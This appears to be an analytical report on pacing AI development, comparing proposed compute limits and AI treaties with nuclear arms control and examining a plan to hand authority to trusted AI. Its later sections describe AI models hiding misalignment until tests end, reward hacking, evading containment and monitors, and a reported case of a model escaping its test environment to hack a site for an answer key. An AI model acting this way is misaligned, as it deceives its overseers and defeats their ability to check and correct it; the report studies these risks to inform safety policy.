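Along with his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the postponement, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and by January the company will have better methods to use in the run.

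Waiting periods do more, because they keep the newest model out of the work of building the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. The project estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. If the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law applied to every improvement from January 2027, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of wide ranges. Such delays are useful to a company that needs time to test a model, but they are far shorter than the ten years that the hardwired pause or Plan A is meant to provide.

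### Limits on the compute that companies spend on research

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI. This addresses a weakness of the training-run cap, which leaves companies free to spend their chips on experiments. Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* cites an estimate that final training runs take only about a tenth of a company's research compute.

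In its August proposals for the United States, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would therefore be paying for work that its competitors could use, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. Companies also could not buy AI-generated training data from outside or train on customers' conversations, since either would turn compute for serving customers into compute for research.

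The effect would be substantial at first. Suppose a company now spends half its compute on making models more capable. The project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute, so the company would be left with the equivalent of 10 per cent, a fivefold cut. By the project's rule of thumb that ten times the compute makes progress five times faster, progress would slow about threefold. But the limits are percentages of total compute, so if the company's total tripled every year, its research compute would return to the old level in about 18 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentages, and the project proposes that they do so based on measured capability.

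Instead of these shares, companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research, a much longer wait than Amodei's. This gains more time at high levels of capability, where the project thinks time is most valuable.

Calero would set an absolute limit on each company's research compute per year, which would not rise as the company's data centres grew. A progressive tax would apply just below the limit, so companies would drop their least valuable research first, and small companies would pay nothing. The tax would become less effective as better AI made companies willing to pay more. Companies could earn a higher limit by showing that they could manage faster progress safely. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model.

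Calero prefers a slowly rising limit to a short pause because it releases some of the overhang that a pause would build up. The remaining overhang makes the ceiling cheaper for everyone else to reach and more tempting to break.

Companies could evade the limit by moving research into affiliates or by labelling it as work for customers. Auditors could compare a company's total compute with what its customers used, but they would detect a large training run more easily than thousands of small experiments. Limits on each company also restrain only the leaders, while smaller rivals catch up.

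A limit on research would also need a definition of research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but then the company would have no reason to spend compute on safety or on outside customers. Their narrower definition largely ignores work that takes little compute, which keeps it practical. But many innovations take few chips to discover, so a research limit would slow the testing of ideas at scale much more than their invention.

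### Pledges, domestic rules and treaties

None of these proposals is an international agreement, and most are not yet rules of any kind.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | Voluntary steps by one company |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | Proposed standard among companies, with no first limit |
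| Amodei's five principles | Outline for US legislation |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Proposal for US regulation |
| Calero's research cap and tax | Policy design that no government has adopted |

The companies' own steps are the easiest to reverse and the hardest to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs a predictable, verifiable slowdown, not one-off decisions by companies. A law could provide this within the United States. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a stricter bill that would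 ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The United States and China would need a test that both trusted, access to each other's unreleased models, and a rule for raising the limit to turn a capability ceiling into a treaty. Each would learn a great deal about the other's abilities, including in cyberattack, and might prefer to keep its own secret. They would still need the chip registers and inspections that a compute cap requires, because otherwise the ceiling would bind only those who declared their work.

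A treaty on research compute could do without the common test, but inspectors would have to verify how each country used its chips. Embedded auditors may be enough for a private company, but a government can tamper with equipment inside its own data centres, so the AI Futures Project expects an international version to need monitoring hardware, such as devices that record network traffic. Without such hardware ready, the parties might have to switch off most of their chips for a time. Inspectors would also have to check who was buying AI services and why, because a government could have a state laboratory buy them from a national company for AI research, and the company's accounts would show only ordinary sales.

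Neither government has shown much interest. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". China has some reason to be suspicious of Amodei's plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that the plan combines an offer of coordination with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

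The United States could still begin alone. ChinaTalk argues that limiting American research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Lifland doubts this would gain enough time. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use that time to seek a deal with China.

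## How long arms treaties have lasted and what ended them

Any deal between the United States and China to slow AI would have to outlast the leaders who signed it. Rival powers have made similar deals before, mostly about nuclear weapons, with mixed results.

| Agreement | In force | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Expired, though both sides went on observing it for some years |
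| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired three years later |
| Iran nuclear deal | From 2016 | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |
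| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since 1970 | Still in force |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | Still in force |

The first five were agreements between Washington and Moscow, and their median life was 15 years.

### SALT I: a cap on launchers but not on warheads

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, together called SALT I. The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Negotiators counted launchers because silos and submarines were visible by satellite, much as drafters of AI treaties count computation because inspectors can measure it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that neither country could build more silos for land-based missiles, but both could modernise the launchers they had.

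The freeze suited the United States because it was already fitting its missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. Russian Life (2007) reports that the United States had kept 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-based missiles since 1967, while the Soviet land-based force grew from about 1,000 to 1,500 during the talks. The completed MIRV programme put three warheads on 550 of the American land-based missiles and about ten on 496 of the submarine-based ones. The same 1,710 missiles could then deliver about 7,300 warheads to separate targets.

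The American lead didn't last. *Diverting the Arms Race* describes how the State Department wanted to ban MIRVs, while the White House and the Pentagon opposed a ban. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority, but they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry heavier warheads. According to an official US Department of Defense history, new Soviet missiles within the SALT I limits became a real threat to the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, once they had accurate multiple warheads.

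The United States tested MIRVs in 1968 and began to deploy them in 1970, before SALT I, so the treaty did not cause the switch to them. They were first meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but deployment continued even after the ABM Treaty removed most of that purpose. A cap on training runs would leave better algorithms unrestricted, as SALT I left MIRVs. Developers are already improving their algorithms and would have more reason to do so once they couldn't build bigger models.

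The two governments took 19 years to correct the mistake. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the US Senate never ratified the treaty. START I, signed in 1991, capped warheads as well as launchers. AI negotiators would have much less time. Over about eight years, MIRVs multiplied the number of warheads per American launcher by roughly 1.2 a year, whereas even low estimates of algorithmic progress are about threefold a year.

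### Treaties that ended for political reasons

START I survived the dissolution of the Soviet Union, which came less than five months after the treaty was signed. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet obligations. New START then set lower limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers on each side, as the Quincy Institute notes. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep observing the limits, but inspections had stopped.

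New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021. Before it expired, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year without the monitoring. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, but he did not take up the offer. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) reports that the Trump administration now wants a wider arrangement that includes China.

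Numerical limits on missiles are somewhat useful even without agreed monitoring, because countries can still observe silos and submarine bases by satellite. Limits on AI training would be much less useful without it, because satellite images can show where a data centre is but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model.

An expiry date makes a treaty easier to lose, but the ABM and INF treaties had none and ended anyway. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that some strategists had come to see both as too restrictive. The INF Treaty barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, while China, which never joined, built many of them. The end of one treaty can also lead a country to give up another. Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the day after the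 United States left the ABM Treaty.

The Iran deal had the weakest domestic support. Iran, the United States and five other powers agreed in 2015 to limit Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate, where it would have failed. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region.

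Putting an AI agreement to the Senate might give it broader support, but would not stop a later president from withdrawing. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush still withdrew from it without asking Congress. Astral Codex Ten concludes from START and the Iran deal that governments should plan to achieve what they want from an AI slowdown within a decade or two.

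### What the NPT and the Montreal Protocol had

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons. The others promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine countries have it today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal.

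The NPT's indefinite extension helped it last, because supporters no longer had to win a vote to renew it. But the ABM Treaty was also indefinite, and it still ended. The NPT's greater advantage is that the most powerful countries gain from it. They keep their own nuclear weapons and share an interest in stopping other countries from getting them. Many of the countries that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons were protected instead by an alliance with a nuclear power. PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia* points out that both countries remained in the multilateral treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons while their bilateral treaties lapsed.

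For most countries, an AI treaty would resemble the NPT, because they could give up training frontier models in exchange for access to existing ones. For the United States and China, it would be more like START, because each would have to limit its own training. Such mutual limits are less durable, and the rest of the treaty would depend on them. The Quincy Institute observes in a brief on nuclear cooperation that nonproliferation has a better chance when the great powers act as partners.

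The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a limit that has to become stricter. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first they agreed to halve consumption by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved up the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing members can tighten the schedule for chemicals already covered. The change then binds all members without new ratification.

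A compute cap needs a similar mechanism, but MIRI's agreement lets either the United States or China veto any reduction. Negotiators could instead write a yearly reduction into the treaty that would take effect unless both governments agreed to suspend it. Neither could then weaken the cap by refusing to act. Either could still leave the treaty, and would have a reason to if the schedule turned out to be stricter than necessary.

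Economics also helped the ozone treaty. Chemical companies developed substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries pay for them, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. As the substitutes improved, compliance became cheaper. Under an AI treaty, existing models and specialised systems could replace some of what larger models would offer, but nobody has a substitute for the strategic advantage of being far ahead. Each improvement in algorithms would also reduce the computing power needed to cheat.

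Some producers broke the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the gas had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The scientists could find the violation by sampling the air because the gas spreads around the world, but a secret training run leaves no such trace.

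### Breakout time, from uranium to AI

Breakout time depends on how much work a defector still has to do and how quickly it can do it. For uranium, both are measurable. Centrifuges raise the share of the isotope uranium-235, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units. The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 old centrifuges, each of which managed about 0.9 units a year:

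4,800 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.05 years.

Iran could also keep a small stock of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. Using it would have cut two or three months from the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for a bomb, though reorganising its equipment would have added some time. The negotiators aimed for a total of a year. Before the deal, when Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and a much larger stock, the United States estimated the total at two to three months.

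The year was meant to give other countries time to detect a violation, reimpose sanctions and, if necessary, use force. But the United States left the deal first. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them one by one. In February 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. The governments involved had the warning time the deal's designers wanted, but did not use it to restore the deal.

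A September 2026 proposal would have governments set the limit on AI in the same way, based on how long a well-equipped team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one. This favours a lower cap than a test of whether models are safe would, because better models speed up the work of building their successors. For example, a defector might need 12 months to get from 60 to 80 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability, but only six more to get the rest of the way. A cap at 60 per cent would then leave 18 months to respond and a cap at 80 per cent only six, even if the models permitted under both caps were harmless in themselves.

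The proposal contrasts this with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb doesn't speed up production of the other half. That is true, but partly enriching uranium does reduce the work left to make it weapons-grade. About two-thirds of that work is done by the time uranium reaches 3.67 per cent purity, and about nine-tenths by 20 per cent. Iran's negotiating partners insisted on a low purity limit for much the same reason that the proposal calls for a low limit on AI training.

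The proposal recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years, because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. An error that large would still leave governments a year to react if the estimate were three years, but only four months if it were one year, which may not be enough. The proposal also estimates that fully autonomous AI research is only one or two years away at the current pace, so freezing development at today's frontier would leave too little time. Governments would have to withdraw the newest models, restrict chips more tightly, or both. Halving the number of permitted chips might allow a somewhat better model at the same breakout time.

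The proposal is right that the cap should depend on how fast others can respond, but AI has no equivalent of uranium enrichment's separative work unit. Nobody can say what "80 per cent of the way" means, and forecasts of automated research differ by years. It is also hard to verify that models have been withdrawn, and a defector could always start from the best published ones. Restricting chips would lengthen breakout time more dependably.

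### Estimates for an AI treaty

The AI Futures Project estimated how long its own Plan A might last in a supplement on "deal decline". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the result as a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.3 per cent annually, and the agreement would have a 27 per cent chance of lasting twenty years without collapsing or becoming seriously impaired.

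Nobody has tried a treaty limiting frontier AI training runs, but past arms treaties offer a rough comparison. The five treaties between Washington and Moscow were in force for a total of about 93 years before they expired or broke down, counting New START only until its suspension. Three broke down (ABM, INF and New START), or one for every 31 years in force. At that rate, the chance of a treaty breaking down within ten years is about 28 per cent. The sample is tiny, and it doesn't account for treaties that never took effect, such as SALT II, or the years in which Russia was probably already violating the INF Treaty, so the true risk was higher.

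It seems reasonable to assume that an AI treaty would be somewhat more likely to break down than an arms treaty like START. START limited weapons that neither government wanted to use, while an AI treaty would restrict a technology that companies, armies and voters use every day.

War games suggest much the same. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wrote in an online discussion that his team had war-gamed this sort of regime a number of times and that it often broke down, which is his main reason for doubting a 30-year pause. He gave no figures, and a few players in a game make decisions in an afternoon that governments would argue over for months. War games are more useful for finding ways a treaty could fail than for estimating how often it would. Larsen also thinks governments can make such a regime harder to leave, and he strongly favours doing so. Plan A's threat to destroy a violator's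 data centres is one attempt to do this.

### Whether fear is enough to prevent cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China invest so heavily in it. Supporters of a treaty often reply that both governments will hold back once they understand the danger. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought neither government would even attempt a covert project, because both would be afraid of AI.

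Another reader answered that each country can gain an advantage by building AI somewhat more powerful than is best for the two together, however much they fear it. If both think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower cap, and each will then be tempted to exceed it.

A simple model shows how this works. Let *x* be the capability of a country's AI. The country gains *b* for each unit of capability and a further *p* for each unit by which it leads its rival. Its AI also imposes an expected harm of *hx*²/2 on each of the two countries, so *h* measures the danger. The gains from leading cancel out between them, and the best common cap is

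x = b / 2h.

Doubling the danger halves the cap. But a country that goes slightly over the cap gains *b* + *p* per extra unit and suffers additional harm of *hx*, which equals *b*/2 at the cap. Its net gain per unit is therefore *b*/2 + *p*, however large *h* is. The reader's argument is correct in this model.

However, the total profit from cheating does depend on the danger. A cheat stops when further capability would harm it more than it gains, and by then it has gained (*b*/2 + *p*)² / 2*h*. With *b* = 2 and *p* = 1, the figures are:

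| Danger (h) | Agreed cap | Temptation at the cap, per unit | Total profit from the best violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

If inspectors catch half of all violations and a country that is caught loses 3, the expected loss from cheating is 1.5. A country then gains by cheating in the first row but not in the other two. Fear alone never makes a country comply in this model, but it does mean that weaker inspections and milder penalties can be enough.

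This helps only if leaders believe in the danger. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks they have more reason to believe in it than they do with nuclear weapons. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions. Superintelligence could also help a president or a company seize power at home, so people inside each country have their own reasons to want a limit. But a leader who expects to control the result will see a large *p* and a small *h*.

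Transparency can deter such a leader if others are likely to discover violations. The reader who doubted that anyone would start a covert project gave spies an over 70 per cent chance of finding one, but assumed the world had already dismantled its chip industry. The history of biological weapons suggests more caution. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning them, which has no inspections, and secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments became suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in 1979, but only learned the scale of the programme when a senior scientist defected ten years later. An AI treaty would have inspectors, but a covert AI project might need far fewer people, which could make it harder to find.

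The other reply in the discussion was that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. In game theory's less idealistic version, a country complies today so that others will deal with it later. The United States and the Soviet Union had this reason to comply, since each expected to negotiate with the other again. Reputation is a much weaker restraint on a government that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage, because it would no longer need other countries to trust it.

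Friedman thinks the AI Futures Project mistakes a shared interest for a workable bargain. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't give a country a reason to stay in the treaty as its relative power changes. Plan A offers China time to catch up and access to American algorithms, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. Governments built nuclear arms control roughly this way over several decades. If AI research is as close to full automation as Kokotajlo believes, they don't have decades for an AI treaty and would have to accept intrusive inspections before they had built much trust.

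## Handing over to trusted AI

An arms treaty lasts only while each new government chooses to keep it. In the last stage of Plan A, people would end that dependence through a handover, giving trusted AI lasting authority over a few of the decisions that presidents and generals make today. Trusted AI is AI whose alignment people have established well enough to let it do safety research or enforce agreements with little checking. After the handover, the treaty could lapse, because AI that both sides trusted would prevent the acts the treaty forbids.

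### From containment to trust

Under Plan A, the common ceiling on capabilities stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Nobody has to trust this AI at first. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, rests on containment. The AI runs in guarded data centres that it could not leave even if it tried. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor it and report anything suspicious to people. Human and AI teams keep attacking these defences, and engineers repair whatever the teams break.

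In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that containment can work at this level because a human expert can still judge whether an AI has done a task properly. He expects the monitoring to show that the AI is somewhat misaligned, perhaps dishonest in certain situations because of its training. For example, some programming exercises in today's training data have no legitimate solution, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies in a race don't have time to find and remove all these exercises, but under a treaty they would. They could also keep designs that reason in readable text, even if unreadable ones were five times as efficient. Computing power grows about fivefold a year in the first years of Plan A, so they would give up roughly one year of growth.

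Kokotajlo hopes that a few years of such work will lead to AI that is aligned, but "non-robustly". The AI would have a strong aversion to lying, and researchers could explain how training had produced that aversion. They could not prove that the AI would stay honest in untested situations, or that the successors it designed would be honest. But it would do research without trying to sabotage the results.

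That research is the purpose of the pause. Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve alignment for superintelligence in a decade, but thinks a billion AI researchers working at 100 times human speed plausibly could in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year. They might invent AI designs that allow mathematical proofs about their behaviour, or build a chain of trust in which each generation of AI designs a more reliable successor. Kokotajlo accepts that there may be no robust solution.

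The plan works only if AI can be capable enough to do this research without being capable enough to break out. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a guide to one of the scenario's draft supplements, names the two limits. "Min-H" is the lowest level of general capability at which AI could take over the safety work, and "Max-C" is the highest level at which containment still works. Nobody knows whether Min-H is below Max-C. In the discussion on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader doubted that containment would hold, and one of the scenario's authors replied that if it didn't, governments would have to pause at a lower level. That would be safer, but it would leave more of the research to humans, who Kokotajlo estimates would probably need more than ten years.

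The plan also offers rewards to misaligned AI that cooperates. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether these systems have enough continuity for a promise to mean anything to them, and whether training AI to seek the truth works well. In the scenario, AI lie detectors become reliable only in 2037, so the first part of the pause would have to proceed without them. Another reader wanted the plan to consider what people would owe these systems if they were conscious. In that case, the plan would confine billions of minds for years.

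### The decisions that AI would take over

Alexander places the handover around 2040 and limits it to the "sovereignty layer" of government, where AI would have the final say over the few actions that could wreck everything else. For example, if somebody staged a coup and ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. The American president and the Chinese leader would still run the "policy layer", which covers day-to-day decisions.

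Alexander argues that breaking a treaty, secretly violating it and starting a nuclear war are all human decisions. If trusted AI could veto them, a newly elected president could not restart the race, and a rival would not have to fear that one might. That would remove the plan's main reason for haste. The AI Futures Project's own estimate of the risk of collapse works out at about 6.3 per cent a year, which would give a treaty only a 2 per cent chance of surviving from 2040 to 2100.

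Superintelligence therefore wouldn't have to follow at once. People would need stronger evidence to build an aligned superintelligence than to trust AI at the level of human experts. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. He thinks that if the AI said it needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give it that time.

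To make such a long wait safe, the AI would need more than a veto over nuclear weapons. It would also need authority over data centres, chip factories and inspections to prevent a new race. One danger that Alexander lists comes from outside governments, as chips and algorithms improve until a university can train a dangerous model on its own equipment. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year for 60 years, a training run that takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP today would take a single H100 about six minutes. No trend is likely to continue for that long, but even a much smaller improvement would force the trusted AI to control the spread of methods or watch computers in private hands, and the handover would no longer be narrow.

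### Whether anyone could trust AI today

Passing tests is weak evidence of alignment if the AI knows about the tests. Kokotajlo gives this as a main reason why alignment takes time. A capable AI that realises it is misaligned may hide this until it no longer needs to, so developers can't simply wait for failures and correct them. Before a handover, people would need evidence that would look different if the AI were only pretending to be aligned.

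Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Suppose a misaligned model behaved well only when it suspected a test, and it suspected 95 per cent of tests. It would misbehave in the other 5 per cent, so a few hundred tests would almost certainly expose it. A more careful model would behave well unless it was sure that nobody was testing it, so more tests of the same kind would not help.

The break-out that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 shows that current models are far from deserving such trust. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* recounts that a model used previously unknown software flaws to leave its test environment, then hacked Hugging Face in search of an answer key. That failure was visible, so OpenAI could learn from it, but Kokotajlo worries more about failures that become obvious only when it is too late to correct them.

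Plan A's data centres are meant to be much harder for an AI to escape. Alexander describes network links so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Such defences would make it safer to use an untrusted AI for research, but they would not make a handover safe, because people could no longer contain an AI that controlled nuclear weapons.

Plan A's monitors would depend heavily on reading what models write as they reason. Kokotajlo compares a model on a long task to somebody who forgets everything except their own written notes. It would be hard for such a model to carry out a complicated plan without writing some of it down. Monitoring offers less protection on short tasks, which a model may be able to think through without notes.

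Plan A partly addresses this. Once the race stops, companies lose their incentive to adopt unreadable designs, and Kokotajlo would have them change training so that models depend more on written reasoning. They would need to do this before the pause begins in the mid-2030s, because containment would rely on it from the start.

Researchers could also look inside the model. Kokotajlo imagines textbooks that explain how an AI first learned the concept of honesty and how later training made it act on that concept. Nobody can write such a textbook about today's frontier models.

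Under Plan A, researchers would have most of a decade and a vast amount of AI help, but that help would come from the systems they were trying to understand. As of December 2026, researchers have some tools that could help contain AI at the level of human experts, but no accepted way to show that such an AI deserves lasting authority.

### Agreement between rivals, and whose values the AI would serve

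Even good evidence that an AI could be trusted would have to convince both Washington and Beijing. If an American laboratory showed that its AI was honest, Chinese officials might still suspect that it was secretly loyal to the United States. Plan A's total research transparency would help, because Chinese experts could study how the Americans had trained the AI. But they would also have to confirm that the AI controlling the missiles was the one described in the published research, without seeing its weights, which the plan keeps secret.

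The plan has no procedure for deciding when the evidence is good enough for a handover. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* quotes a reply from one of the plan's authors, who writes that the team would gladly adopt a better structure than case-by-case bargaining if somebody proposed one. Such bargaining can settle a dispute about a new training method, since governments can ban the method later. It is a poor way to settle a handover, because a government that gave up control of its weapons before its rival did would be exposed if the talks then failed. Both governments would probably want to agree on the tests years in advance and transfer control at the same moment.

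They would also have to decide whom the AI serves. An AI that obeys the president in everything can't stop the president from leaving the treaty. To do that, it would have to put something else above the president's orders, such as the treaty, a constitution or the interests of humanity. The handover would remove the political causes of collapse only if the AI did this, but national leaders would find a fully obedient AI much easier to accept.

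Alexander thinks the most likely outcome is that each country gives its AI its own values, or leaves the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs then settle their conflicts by bargaining that humans can't follow. The bargaining might succeed where diplomacy fails. If each side could check that the other's AI would keep its promises, the AIs could make commitments that no elected government can make for its successors. But that would require the same evidence that the AIs are honest as the handover itself, and people couldn't tell whether the terms were fair.

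Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement worried about values that never change. One pointed out that a religious believer could ask an AI to keep them faithful for ever, and that others might copy this to prove their own devotion. Someone in the discussion also suggested that AI should follow what people would want if they knew much more and had thought for much longer, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. Others objected that after a thousand years of thought, a person might want things their present self would find alien.

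### Flawed research by untrusted AI

Researchers at MIRI expect Plan A to fail before the handover. As Kokotajlo describes their view, human decision-makers would approve an AI that seemed aligned but was not, and the honest research workforce would never exist. Kokotajlo's team also considers such a mistaken approval the most likely way for the plan to fail once governments have adopted it. The danger is greatest in the early years, when regulators have little experience.

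The amount of research would make mistakes hard to find. If 100,000 people checked the work of a billion AI researchers running at 100 times human speed, each person would have to check a million researcher-years of work every year. Other AI systems would have to do nearly all the checking. Relying on them is safe for a mathematical proof, which a simple program can verify, but much less safe for an argument about whether the proof's assumptions describe a real AI. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* predicts that human understanding will become the bottleneck, so a smarter AI would not speed up the research, because people would have to hold it back until they understood its results.

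A treaty at least allows time to test whether AI systems can be trusted. Researchers could give the same problem to separately developed systems and compare the answers, plant known errors to see whether the AI reviewers report them, and retrain any model that failed. These checks are good at catching one dishonest system among several honest ones, but less useful against an error common to all the systems. Such an error is a real possibility because companies use similar data and methods, and under Plan A would share them with each other.

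Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent, though individual team members give different answers, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His figure looks low given the team's estimate, cited by Friedman, that the treaty has a roughly 48 per cent chance of failing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If half of those failures restarted the race, and AI escaped human control in half of the races, that would account for 12 of the 15 percentage points, leaving only three for everything else, including the regulators' mistakes that the team worries about most. The team may expect a later race to be less deadly because people would know more about alignment.

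The plan looks better than trying the same thing without a treaty. The roadmap behind the *Distillation* describes how a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months should prepare to hand nearly all safety research and strategic decisions over to AI. It concedes that the most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

### A decision that nobody can take back

Once AI controls a country's weapons and data centres, people may be unable to remove it. Governments could keep a way to cancel the handover, but a future president could then use it to leave the treaty, which would defeat the handover's purpose. A trial period would partly solve this. For some years, the AI could advise on decisions about weapons and data centres while humans kept control and compared its advice with what they did. But an AI that was only pretending to be trustworthy would behave well during the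 trial.

Kokotajlo replies that nobody is forced to hand over anything. If alignment remained unsolved in 2040, governments could extend the pause for as long as necessary. This is an important safeguard, but a longer pause gives the treaty more time to fail. At a failure rate of 6.3 per cent a year, the treaty would have a 28 per cent chance of failing during a five-year extension. If half of such failures ended in disaster, each year of delay would add about 3 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and waiting would be worthwhile only while another year of research lowered the risk of a bad handover by more than that. Early in the pause it probably would. Later, governments might have to choose between handing over to an AI they didn't fully trust and relying on a treaty that was failing.

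The team has run about ten war games that start with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. These games went much better on average than its others, but roughly two ended badly in a similar way. In one of them, governments restricted computing power without finding out what companies did with the rest. Alignment research made little progress in several years, then a new administration removed the limits and misaligned AI took over. A few games can't show how likely this is, but they illustrate that an extension gains little unless alignment research continues.

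The scenario allows little time for such a large step: alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and the handover follows in 2040. A reader of the announcement asked why the world would need such a fast and centralised handover if everything was going well by 2038. Most citizens could hardly understand the evidence in two years, let alone consent to what it justified. A slower handover might begin with a less dangerous power, such as deciding which data centres inspectors visit, and extend to weapons after a decade or more. But that would expose the treaty to ordinary politics for longer.

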